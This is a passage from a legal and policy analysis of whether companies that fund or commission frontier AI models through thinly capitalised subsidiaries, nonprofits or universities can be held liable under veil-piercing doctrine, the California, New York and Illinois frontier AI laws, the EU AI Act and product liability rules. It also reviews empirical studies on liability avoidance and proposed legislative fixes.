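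Neither study found a case in which a court made the shareholders of a publicly traded company pay its debts. That pattern protects Microsoft's shareholders, but not Microsoft when it owns another company.

John Matheson, another law professor, looked only at parents and subsidiaries in a 2009 study and found that courts pierced the corporate veil in 20.56 per cent of cases between January 1990 and March 2008. His separate study of all kinds of owners over almost the same period put the rate at 31.86 per cent, according to FBT Gibbons' *alter ego piercing the mists of metaphor*. Oh's figure for corporate parents from 1990 to 2006 was 38.96 per cent, nearly twice Matheson's rate for parents. Oh attributed the gap to differences in how he and Matheson built their datasets. One of those differences probably raises Oh's rate. He left out cases that judges decided before trial, which is how Kodak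 won against the keyboard users, and parents with strong defences often win at that stage.

A funder should therefore not treat 41 per cent as its chance of losing. Matheson's 20 per cent is a better guide to disputes that produce a ruling on a parent's liability, though neither figure covers everyone a subsidiary injures.

### Do injured people do better than lenders?

Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil less often for tort claimants than for contract claimants. Most scholars had expected the opposite, because accident victims, unlike lenders, never chose to deal with the company. Part of the explanation may be that about two-thirds of Thompson's tort cases involved corporate owners, who usually do better in court.

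Oh found that tort claims succeeded slightly more often than contract claims overall, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of his period. From 1986 to 2006, courts pierced the corporate veil in 43.48 per cent of tort cases and 46.56 per cent of contract cases. He also grouped claims by whether the claimant had chosen to deal with the company. Claimants who had made no such choice won more often, 52.83 per cent against 47.50, but the whole advantage came from cases against individuals. Against corporate parents, the two groups won almost equally often, at 41.45 and 41.35 per cent.

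American judges therefore show little sign of giving a bystander harmed by an AI model better odds against a parent company than they give a bank that lent to the lab. *Disregarding the Salomon Principle* (Dignam and Oh, 2018) studied 213 British cases from 1885 to 2014 and found that tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims, though success rates for both were low. Individual owners were again more exposed than corporate ones.

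State law seems to matter a good deal, and a funder can influence which state's law applies by where it incorporates the subsidiary. In Oh's cases, courts applying Delaware law pierced the veil against corporate parents 21.43 per cent of the time, though the sample is tiny, apparently three cases out of fourteen. Under California law the rate was 51.79 per cent, slightly higher than against individuals. Under Maryland law, no veil-piercing claim against a corporate parent succeeded.

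### Which facts predict success?

Owners run the greatest risk of being held liable for a company's debts when they misrepresent the company. In Thompson's cases, courts pierced the veil 94 per cent of the time when they found misrepresentation, and refused 92 per cent of the time when they noted its absence. Some labels had even higher piercing rates. Courts that called a company an "instrumentality" of its owner pierced in 73 of 75 cases, but judges tend to use that word after they have decided the case, so it predicts very little.

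Shared personnel, which nearly every corporate group has, mattered much less. Courts pierced the corporate veil in 43 per cent of cases where they mentioned shared directors, about the average, and in 81 per cent where they mentioned shared business activity. These numbers fit the decisions for Kodak and Diamond, which were not held liable even though their people sat on their subsidiaries' boards.

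Inadequate capital came up in court less often than scholars had assumed. It was an issue in only 120 of Thompson's cases, and courts pierced the corporate veil in 73 per cent of those. Only 12 of the 120 were tort cases, and claimants won nine of them, but 12 cases are too few to say much about an underfunded AI subsidiary. In Oh's study, which recorded only the reasons that seemed to decide a case, inadequate capital led to piercing a little over 60 per cent of the time. Oh also found that tort claimants did best with evidence of financial misconduct, such as an owner draining the company's accounts, and that proof of control mattered more in contract cases.

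In *Finding Order in the Morass* (2014), Macey and Mitts offered a simpler explanation, arguing that courts really pierce the corporate veil for three reasons: to carry out the purpose of a statute, to stop owners from getting credit by misrepresentation, and to settle a bankrupt company's affairs in an orderly way. To test this, they classified 1,000 opinions by hand and used them to train a simple program to learn which words go with which results. The program then classified another 8,380 opinions. Its classifications matched those made by hand 76.6 per cent of the time.

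If a lack of capital is not by itself a reason to pierce the corporate veil, someone hurt by a chatbot would have a hard time recovering from the lab's backer. That person has not lent the lab money or relied on anything it said about its finances, and there may be no relevant statute.

Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh repeated Macey and Mitts's study with better tools and reached different conclusions, as they explain in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). They classified 1,000 opinions by hand and had the language model Claude classify the same opinions without seeing their answers. They then combined Claude's predictions with those of a program like Macey and Mitts's and used the combined system to predict the outcomes of 16,202 more opinions. A company's capital and its respect for corporate formalities were both important, but combinations of words and phrases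 mattered even more than any traditional factor. This suggests that judges weigh facts in light of one another rather than simply adding them up.

The newer study is larger and its method is more accurate. Barnard and Oh estimate that their own hand classifications were right about 90 per cent of the time, and that the combined system did slightly better with a later version of Claude. But both studies analyse what judges wrote, and a judge may write at length about thin capital after deciding against the owner for another reason.

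The decisions may also be less arbitrary than their reputation suggests. Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil*, found that in about three-quarters of the cases where courts pierced the veil, they could reasonably have found that the owner had deceived creditors or siphoned off assets. A funder that does neither avoids the most common grounds for piercing, though the remaining quarter of cases is not negligible.

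### The cases that nobody counts

All these studies depend on written decisions, which most disputes never produce. Christina Boyd and David Hoffman partly avoided this problem by following the dockets, the lists of everything filed in a case, for a sample of veil-piercing claims in the federal trial courts. According to Oh, they found that 66 per cent of the cases settled. If 100 people injured by a lab sued its parent and settled at that rate, at most 34 would get a judge's decision.

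The 34 would not be typical either. When both sides can see who will win, they have little reason to pay for a trial, so the cases that reach judgment tend to be close. Each side should win about half of these, however strict the law is. Oh's overall rate of 48.51 per cent fits that prediction, which is a reason not to treat it as a measure of the law's strictness. *If the Veil Doesn’t Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) found no significant downward trend over thirty years. The law may have been stable, or lawyers may have adjusted their settlements as it changed.

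Thompson pointed out that settlements could hide how much a subsidiary's capital matters. Parents who expect to lose because their subsidiary is underfunded settle before trial, so the worst examples don't appear among decided cases. If a parent gave its training company $5 million and had an internal memo predicting a billion-dollar disaster, its lawyers would probably advise it to settle too.

Oh thinks, however, that settlements distort these figures less than they distort most legal statistics, because courts usually consider veil piercing late in a case, after deciding whether the company itself did wrong. Texas offers some support. Claimants there won 38.83 per cent of cases before the state's Supreme Court relaxed the test in *Castleberry*, 60 per cent in the next three years, and 40.22 per cent after the legislature intervened. The rate should hardly have changed if settlements always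 evened out the odds, but the middle period had only fifteen claims.

Studies of veil-piercing cases also leave out injured people who never sue. Someone with a $50,000 claim may never find a lawyer to sue a company with no assets and then its parent, so a separate entity may protect its backer most by deterring lawsuits. Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, concluded that defendants can do little to insulate themselves from veil piercing "apart from being very big", which describes most companies that could pay for a frontier model.

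### Why an empty company takes less care

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell set out the theory that a judgment-proof company ignores any harm beyond what it could pay for.

Suppose a lab is about to release a model that might cause $1 billion of harm, and the law will make it pay whether or not it was careless. With no safety work, the chance of disaster is 4 per cent. Spending $1 million cuts it to 2 per cent, and spending $5 million cuts it to 1 per cent. The lab's expected cost is its safety spending plus the chance of disaster multiplied by the amount it could pay.

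| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Lab can pay $1 billion | Lab can pay $100 million | Lab can pay $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $40 million | $4 million | $0.2 million |
| $1 million | 2% | $21 million | $3 million | $1.1 million |
| $5 million | 1% | $15 million | $6 million | $5.05 million |

A lab that can pay for all the harm it causes spends $5 million on precautions, because that lowers its total cost, including expected liability, to $15 million. A lab with $100 million spends $1 million. A lab with $5 million spends nothing, which saves it $5 million compared with the first lab but raises the expected harm to everyone else from $10 million to $40 million.

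A lab may still take full care when its assets are less than the harm it could cause. In this example, any lab with more than $400 million would choose the full $5 million of safety work, even though $400 million would cover less than half of the disaster. Shavell also showed that the problem is milder when a company is liable only for carelessness. If a court would treat $5 million of safety work as reasonable care, doing that work frees the lab from liability. Any lab with more than about $200 million would therefore do it, but the lab with $5 million would still do no safety work.

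Insurance alone does not solve this. If there is a 4 per cent risk of a billion-dollar loss, a billion dollars of cover would cost at least $40 million. A company with $5 million to lose has no reason to pay that, since nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

The parent often makes the decision, however, and it has to consider the chance that a court will hold it liable. Suppose the subsidiary has $5 million and its parent could pay the remaining $995 million. If the parent expects courts to pierce the corporate veil at Matheson's rate of about 20 per cent, its expected loss in a disaster is about $210 million, and it would pay for $1 million of safety work. At Oh's 41 per cent, the expected loss is about $415 million, which is just enough to justify the full $5 million of safety work. Those rates come from litigated cases, so the real odds are probably lower. Still, even an uncertain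 threat of liability can make a parent more careful, and small changes in the odds can change what it spends.

### Do real companies behave this way?

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for signs that companies were moving dangerous work into small firms. They compared how the number of small companies changed between 1967 and 1980 in American industries that exposed workers to substances that cause cancer to different degrees. These illnesses can take decades to appear, so owners have time to take the profits out before anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20 per cent.

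That is a large effect, but the evidence is indirect, because the study counted small companies without observing why people set them up. Hazardous industries could have gained small firms for other reasons, such as new technology that made it cheaper to operate on a small scale.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel had a better test in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) because they could compare similar plants before and after a change in the law. Some federal appeals courts had been much tougher than others on parents whose subsidiaries polluted, until *Bestfoods* (1998) narrowed the grounds for holding those parents liable. The ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. Using the emissions that plants report to the Environmental Protection Agency, Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent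 more toxic pollution than the comparison group.

The subsidiaries seem to have polluted more because they invested less in equipment that prevents pollution, not because they produced more. This is close to what Shavell's theory predicts, and it is the best evidence that a parent's legal exposure affects how its subsidiary behaves. The main weakness of this evidence is that plants reported their own emissions, although plants in both groups did so.

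In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas began requiring all its oil and gas operators, including small ones, to post a bond in advance. The bond is a financial guarantee that the state can draw on if an operator leaves a mess behind. He reported that about 6 per cent of operators left the market almost immediately. They were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records. The smallest 80 per cent of the remaining firms cut their oil production by about 4 per cent, while the largest firms, which produced most of the oil, did not change theirs. Pollution outcomes, including those related to groundwater, improved sharply.

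Risky companies pay much more for a bond than sound ones do, so the departure of the worst operators suggests that some had been profitable only because others bore the cost of their accidents. Compulsory insurance for AI developers would rely on the same effect.

### How far this applies to AI training

The Texas operators Boomhower studied are a poor model for frontier labs. There were thousands of them, and a small firm could afford to drill. Only a few companies can pay to train a frontier model, so there are not many small developers for a bond requirement to drive out. With so few companies, an average effect of 5 to 9 per cent is also little help in predicting what any one of them will do.

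A developer can be judgment-proof even though training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A parent can pay for the whole run through a subsidiary that never holds more than $5 million, and own the model at the end. Even a lab that keeps its model can lose most of its value just when victims need compensation, as Character.AI did before its bankruptcy.

Reputation gives AI companies a reason to be careful that an obscure oil driller lacks. Customers and regulators do not always treat affiliated companies as separate, as SpaceX has acknowledged about Grok. A funder whose name is on the product will lose business after a disaster even if it wins every lawsuit.

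Relying too much on reputation would be unwise. The emissions reports that Akey and Appel used are public, and many of the parents had reputations to protect, yet their subsidiaries still polluted more. Reputation also restrains a company best when people can trace the harm to it. A company that quietly pays a university group or a little-known nonprofit to train a model has less to fear from publicity than one that releases the model under its own brand.

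The pollution study is the closest comparison for large funders because it covered established subsidiaries whose parents could pay, and the change that mattered was in the parents' own exposure to liability. The AI equivalent of going without pollution equipment would be skipping safety tests or not delaying a release. These are much harder for outsiders to measure than emissions, so a similar effect among AI companies could go unnoticed for years.

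The largest difference is the size of the possible harm. The studies of factories and wells assume that somebody in the group could pay if the law required it. Some AI researchers and executives warn of disasters that would cost more than any company owns. A parent worth $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of damage can lose only a tenth of that amount, like the $100 million lab in the table.

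Holding that parent liable would still change its behaviour a great deal. A safety measure that cut the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth $10 billion to the parent, so it would have reason to buy most of the measures proposed so far. But the same measure would be worth $100 billion to society as a whole, and the parent would refuse to pay more than $10 billion for it. The parent also could not compensate the victims in full, even if a court held it liable for everything the subsidiary owed.

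## Whom do AI laws treat as the developer?

Judges decide who is liable for a subsidiary or sponsored lab after harm has happened, but legislators can settle part of this in advance by defining which company must manage a model's risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models, and the EU has passed the AI Act. A company that pays another body to train its model has a developer's duties under these laws only if it meets their definition of a developer or, in the EU, a provider.

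The three state laws mainly require developers to publish information and report accidents. They do not compensate victims, but victims could use the resulting records in an ordinary lawsuit. A funder that falls outside the definition of developer has no duty to produce such records.

### The Californian template

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping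 someone make a biological weapon and so contributing to more than 50 deaths.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the law a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The narrower version has since spread to New York, whose Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began in 2025 with a test based on how much a developer spent on computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also uses California's definition of a frontier developer almost word for word.

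Illinois came third with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois law gives large developers until 2028 to publish their plans and hire independent auditors.

The key definitions have changed little since California wrote them. The codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, matches California's 2025 bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records no amendment in the Illinois House, which passed the bill 110 to 0.

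Choosing a trainer in another state or country does little to help a funder avoid these laws. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets the three laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. The firm also reports that only a handful of models today used more than 10^26 operations in training, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, organizations smaller than today's leading labs may be able to train such models.

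### Does paying for a training run "initiate" it?

If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue pays a nonprofit to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and plans to sell the model, the nonprofit is a frontier developer because it trained the model. Whether the company is also one depends on the meaning of "initiated", which none of the three laws defines.

In everyday English, someone who orders and pays for a training run initiates it. This reading also explains why the legislatures added the phrase, since "trained" already covers whoever did the work. Nothing in the definitions limits a model to one developer, so the nonprofit would keep its duties too.

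The company would answer that, because a training run can take months, the legislatures used the phrase to cover a developer that had started a run but not finished it. The rest of the definition in California and New York supports this reading. It requires that the developer "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, wording that fits a finished run and one still under way. The duties also support it, because a large developer's plan must cover how it secures unreleased weights, and a company that only sent money may never have had them.

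The wording about computing power creates a second obstacle, because the company itself must have used that power or intend to use it. A company that runs the nonprofit's job on chips in its own data centre could meet that condition. If it only paid the nonprofit's cloud bill, it could argue that the nonprofit used the chips. The Illinois definition is shorter and does not mention the developer's intentions, so the company loses its best textual support for the argument about time.

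On either reading, a donor that supports a lab's general research does not initiate any particular training run. A company that chose the model's size, wrote the specification and told the lab when to start would struggle to argue that someone else initiated the run. In cases between these two, the company has a reasonable defence that it did not initiate the run, especially as courts often give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties.

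The state could make another argument in New York and Illinois, whose laws define a "person" to include a joint venture, an association or a "group of persons acting in concert". If the company and the nonprofit planned the model together and each did part of the work, the state could treat the pair as the person who trained it. Their combined revenue would then count toward the $500 million threshold. Neither law specifies how such a group would divide its duties or pay a fine. The argument is harder to make in California because SB 53's own definitions do not include "person".

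### Why money alone does not make an affiliate

All three laws define affiliates in the usual way, by control or common control. Control can be indirect, so a company controlled through a chain of shell companies is still an affiliate.

Counting affiliates' revenue works well against a corporate group. A training company with $5 million and no customers would count as a large frontier developer if its parent's group took in $20 billion. But counting the parent's revenue does not make the parent a developer. The subsidiary has to write the safety plan and owes the fine if it breaks that plan.

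The nonprofit in the example is different because the company does not control it. None of the laws defines control. American lawyers would probably borrow the usual meaning from securities regulation, which is the power to direct an organisation's management and policies through shares, a contract or some other means. A company that supplies all of a nonprofit's money but cannot tell its board what to do lacks that power. The company's $20 billion therefore does not count, and the nonprofit is an ordinary frontier developer unless its own revenue exceeds $500 million.

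That classification matters because, in New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek the main civil penalties only from large frontier developers. An ordinary frontier developer must still report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the main penalty provisions set no fine for failing to do so.

The form of payment can decide whether a lab meets the revenue threshold on its own. The laws do not define "gross revenues". A $600 million research fee would presumably count, while a loan of the same size or free use of the funder's chips might not. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A nonprofit that opened in 2027 and received the whole fee that year would have had no revenue in 2026, so it would not be a large developer until 2028, when it might already have finished the model and closed. A new subsidiary would not get this delay, because its parent's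 2026 revenue would count.

New York and Illinois also make large frontier developers disclose who owns them. A developer must list everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more if it or its ultimate parent is privately held, but only holders of at least 50 per cent if the group is publicly traded. These lists would help a claimant trace a parent, but not a donor or a customer that paid for the entire training run. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, though the unit was still hiring.

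### The exemption for New York universities

New York's law does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to New York's universities and research institutes. The consortium's exemption is wider than its university members' exemption because it is not limited to academic research.

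If the company has a private university in New York train the model instead of a nonprofit, the university is exempt when its researchers choose the questions and publish the results. If they build a model to the company's order and license it exclusively to the company, "academic research" describes the work poorly, though the law does not define the term. A company that initiated the training could not use the university's exemption.

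As Morrison Foerster notes, SB 53 has no exemption for academic institutions. Illinois law has none either, although it does not count giving someone a frontier model mainly for research as releasing it. A private university elsewhere could therefore face the strictest duties, since many research universities take in far more than $500 million a year. A funder that used a private university to lower its project's profile might raise it instead.

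State universities, which already have some immunity from lawsuits, may fall entirely outside the New York and Illinois laws. Both laws end their definitions of a person with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that public bodies are not covered. The question is closer for a state university that is legally a corporation, because the definitions also list corporations.

The table shows who would have a developer's duties if the company's own part did not amount to initiating the training.

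| Who trains the model | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's subsidiary | The subsidiary, as a large developer | The subsidiary, as a large developer | The subsidiary, as a large developer |
| An independent nonprofit with little revenue | The nonprofit, as an ordinary developer | The nonprofit, as an ordinary developer | The nonprofit, as an ordinary developer |
| A private New York university doing academic research | The university | Nobody | The university |
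| A state university | Unclear | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |

### Buying, splitting and shrinking a model

A version of the RAISE bill that the New York State Senate considered in 2025 would have made the buyer of a finished model its responsible developer if the trainer transferred its full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and kept none of them. The 2026 text has no such rule.

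Without it, a buyer that did no training is a frontier developer only if it initiated the training. Suppose the nonprofit sells the weights to the company and then dissolves. If the model later causes a serious accident, the developer that had to report it no longer exists, and the company can say that it only bought a finished product. The old rule would have closed this gap only partly, because a trainer that kept even a right to use the model for research would have remained the developer. A company with an exclusive licence would not have become the developer either, since it would not have owned all the rights.

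The 2025 version had a stronger provision for corporate groups. It required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliates jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. The 2026 text omits this clause too, so the usual veil-piercing tests determine whether the parent of a judgment-proof training company is liable, even for a fine under the RAISE Act.

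Two organizations can also divide the training. Suppose a nonprofit trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The laws count later fine-tuning, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. But California and New York define a developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and each party can point out that it used less. The state would reply that the threshold includes the original run, so the nonprofit's 9 × 10^25 counts toward the company's total when the company modifies the model. That seems right, since counting fine-tuning would otherwise serve little purpose. New York could also argue that the two were acting in concert.

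A frontier developer must publish its report when it makes a model available to a third party for use, but not when it hands the model over mainly for development or evaluation. So the nonprofit could pass unfinished weights to the company without publishing a report. If the company's finishing work did not make it a developer, it could then release the model to the public without anyone having published one.

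The company could also sell only a smaller copy, made by distillation. In this process, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one until it performs nearly as well at a fraction of the cost. The 2025 version of the RAISE bill treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model. The definition now in the law has no such provision, so a copy that took less than 10^26 operations to train probably falls outside it. The nonprofit would remain the developer of the large model, but its duties would mostly concern a system the public never uses.

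### Fines without compensation

The New York and Illinois laws give people injured by a frontier model no private right of action and leave enforcement to the attorney general. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. In California the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An incident that causes $1 billion of damage could lead to a $1 million fine, or 0.1 per cent of the loss, and the victims would receive none of it.

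Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* observes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what happens downstream, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take steps against misuse. New York's law favours developers a little more, since it preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or entity was responsible for the harm. A training subsidiary could use that argument to blame its funder, or a funder could use it to blame its lab.

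Victims keep any claims they have under other law, because the New York and Illinois statutes do not limit existing remedies. A published safety plan could help them show what care the developer thought necessary. But breaking one of these laws usually means failing to publish or report something, which rarely causes an injury. The 2025 version of the RAISE bill would have been more useful to victims because it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that prohibition has since been removed.

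### The EU and the company that has a model developed

The EU's AI Act expressly covers commissioned models. Its main duties fall on the provider, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) summarises as anyone who develops an AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. If the company in the example sold the model under its own brand in Europe, it would be the provider in every row of the table above, regardless of who controlled the trainer or whether the trainer was a public university.

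The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the definition to such arrangements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if one entity develops a model for another and the second puts it on the market, the second is the provider. Uploading a model to a site such as Hugging Face does not make the site the provider. For a model that a consortium develops or commissions, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the contracts and the facts. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

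A funder can still avoid being the provider under this definition by keeping its name off the model. CompVis's release of the first Stable Diffusion, which came before the Act, shows how this could happen. A researcher or university that published a frontier model this way would be its provider, and the funder could build a product on the free weights and be responsible only for the product. If the funder modified the model heavily, it would become a provider too. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that is about 7 × 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires.

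Consortium members could also use their contract to name whichever of them has the fewest assets as coordinator. The Commission can rely on the facts instead of the label, but it would need to know those facts.

### Which European loopholes are real?

Yew and colleagues looked for ways companies could obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. They call this "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion. The strategies they describe are hypotheses, since companies had barely begun to respond to the Act, but they support many of them with examples from other fields. Japan, for instance, killed about 330 whales a year under the scientific research exemption to the ban on commercial whaling.

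The AI Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues point out that this exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could keep a project classified as research, at its own lab or at a university, while hiring the best people and building up patents. Yew and colleagues also worry that data or models from exempt research will "leak" into products, and cite Baio's argument about data laundering.

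The words "sole purpose" close most of this gap for the model itself. A lab can train a model under the research exemption, but a company that then sells it gives it another purpose and becomes its provider. The gap can remain for the work around the model, such as datasets and training methods, which may reach a commercial team without any record that they came from exempt work. A new model trained on such a dataset would carry no obvious trace of that work. A funder can also benefit from years of exempt research before deciding whether to sell anything.

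The EU AI Act waives some duties for developers who release the weights of a general-purpose model under a free licence, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A nonprofit that gave away a frontier model would therefore still have the full set of duties, which it might not be able to afford to meet.

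The Act still applies to a model trained outside Europe if the model is sold in Europe. Yew and colleagues note that it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers copying done abroad for training. A provider needs a policy for complying with that law, so a company that trained its model abroad could argue that the policy need not cover the copying.

They also expect companies to pass responsibility to one another, as some already do under European privacy law. Microsoft, for example, has argued that schools using its software, not Microsoft, must tell pupils about their data. A funder could similarly write a contract making the lab responsible for the model's release. The guidelines on commissioned models make that much harder when the funder itself sells the model.

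Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems. That is a lot for a start-up but trivial beside the cost of a frontier model, so a large company would have little reason to restructure a training project just to avoid that expense. It would have a better reason if being the provider also exposed it to claims for damages.

### Who counts as the manufacturer?

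The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives an injured person a right to damages, which the AI Act itself does not. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, as California does, and expressly treats software as a product.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive defines a manufacturer more broadly than the AI Act defines a provider. The definition covers a company that develops or produces a product, one that "has a product designed or manufactured", and one that presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product. Either of the last two is enough on its own, so a funder that ordered the model could be its manufacturer even if the lab released it under the lab's name, a situation the AI Act handles badly.

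The lab would usually be a manufacturer too, since it developed the model. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from any of them. A subsidiary with no assets would therefore give its parent little protection if the parent had commissioned the model, rather than only owned the company that made it. A contract between the funder and the lab could decide who ultimately paid, but it could not reduce what either owed the victim.

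The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that published its weights for other researchers would probably benefit. Under the directive's introductory text, however, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in the software. A company therefore could not avoid liability by having its lab give the model away first.

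The disputed cases will be about sponsorship. A company that writes the specification and pays for delivery has had a product designed, but one that gives a university €50 million for research on language models, with no promise of a particular result, probably has not. A claimant would have to show from the correspondence that the grant was really an order for a product. The directive helps by letting a court make the defendant disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case.

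The directive also allows claims only by individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover photographers whose pictures a lab copied, or a business that loses money after a cyberattack. Its introductory text excludes information as such, so a manufacturer may argue that a chatbot's harmful answer was information and not a software defect. Victims will claim under the national laws that implement the directive, so if a country adopts its law late, they may have to rely on the older rules until then.

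## What rules have been proposed to reach companies behind the developer?

The new European directive can make a company liable for a product it ordered from someone else. None of the American frontier AI laws goes that far, but legislators, campaigners and law professors have suggested several ways to reach a developer's backers. Their proposals differ mainly in what connection to the developer would make a backer liable.

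A funder with no ownership ties to the developer is a hard case for all of these rules. Suppose a company pays an independent nonprofit, which has $5 million, to train a frontier model. The company owns no part of the nonprofit and appoints none of its directors. It takes an exclusive licence to the finished model and sells access through its own service. The model then causes $1 billion of harm.

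### Structures built to avoid liability

The corporate-structure clause that New York considered and dropped came from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have made affiliates jointly liable if they had "purposely and unreasonably" limited their liability through a corporate structure that hindered recovery of penalties or damages.

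The state would not have needed to prove fraud, mixed accounts or total control of the subsidiary, so a well-run but underfunded training company would have protected its parent much less than it does in Delaware. But the clause applied only to cases under the bill, and only the attorney general could sue over harm that a model had caused.

The problem with the clause is that the bill did not define when limiting liability became "unreasonable". Every parent that sets up a subsidiary limits its liability on purpose, and the law encourages this, so a parent might have learned that it had gone too far only after a disaster. Supporters could answer that the bill would have created the evidence a judge needed. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and keep the test results. A parent that had seen an alarming assessment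 would find it hard to justify leaving the developer with $5 million.

In vetoing the bill, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them. He did not mention corporate structure, so the veto is little evidence for or against the clause.

The clause would probably have missed the licensing funder, which is not an affiliate of the nonprofit in the usual sense. The attorney general could have argued that the two were a group "acting in concert" and so a single developer, as New York and Illinois can argue now. SB 1047 would also have made the funder easier to find, because data-centre operators would have had to record the identity and payment source of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

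### Missouri's three triggers

In Missouri, legislators tried to change veil piercing itself. Under the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1769*, which Representative Amato introduced for the 2026 session, courts could pierce the veil after an AI system caused significant harm if any one of these was true:

- Someone had intentionally undercapitalised an AI subsidiary, shell company or other limited liability entity to escape paying damages.
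- A corporate structure had served to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for the harm.
- A parent company or "key stakeholders" had directly controlled decisions about the AI's development, deployment or risks while trying to shield themselves behind layers of companies.

HB 1769's undercapitalisation trigger would have helped victims most. Missouri law, which governed *Radaszewski*, also requires proof that the parent controlled the subsidiary, but the bill would have made deliberate undercapitalisation enough by itself.

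The trigger about deflecting liability is much harder to defend, because limited liability exists to deflect liability. Read literally, the trigger could apply to any AI company with a subsidiary. Supporters could point out that the bill said courts "may" pierce the veil, so judges could have reserved the trigger for real abuses. But judges would then have had no guidance from the trigger about which structures were abusive, and they would have fallen back on the existing tests.

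The bill also did not specify whether it covered companies formed outside Missouri. Courts usually apply the law of the state that chartered a company, so a Delaware training company could have argued that the bill's triggers did not apply to it. SB 1047 did not specify whether it covered out-of-state companies either.

None of this reached a court. An almost identical bill, the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1462*, died in May 2025, according to BillTrack50. In 2026 a House committee combined HB 1769 with a similar bill and approved the result by 10 votes to 0, according to the House's *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. Nobody had spoken against HB 1769 at the hearing, yet the new text, the House's *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769*, omits the veil-piercing clause. It also provides that wrongdoing by the developer shall not "impute liability to the developer",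 which is presumably a drafting error.

The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* kept the three triggers and defined a stakeholder as anyone "with a vested interest in the system". Of all the Missouri texts, this one had the best chance of reaching the licensing funder through veil piercing. The funder has an obvious interest in the model, and victims could argue that it had deliberately paid the nonprofit too little to cover any harm. The definition would also have included customers and small investors, so only the word "key" could have excluded them.

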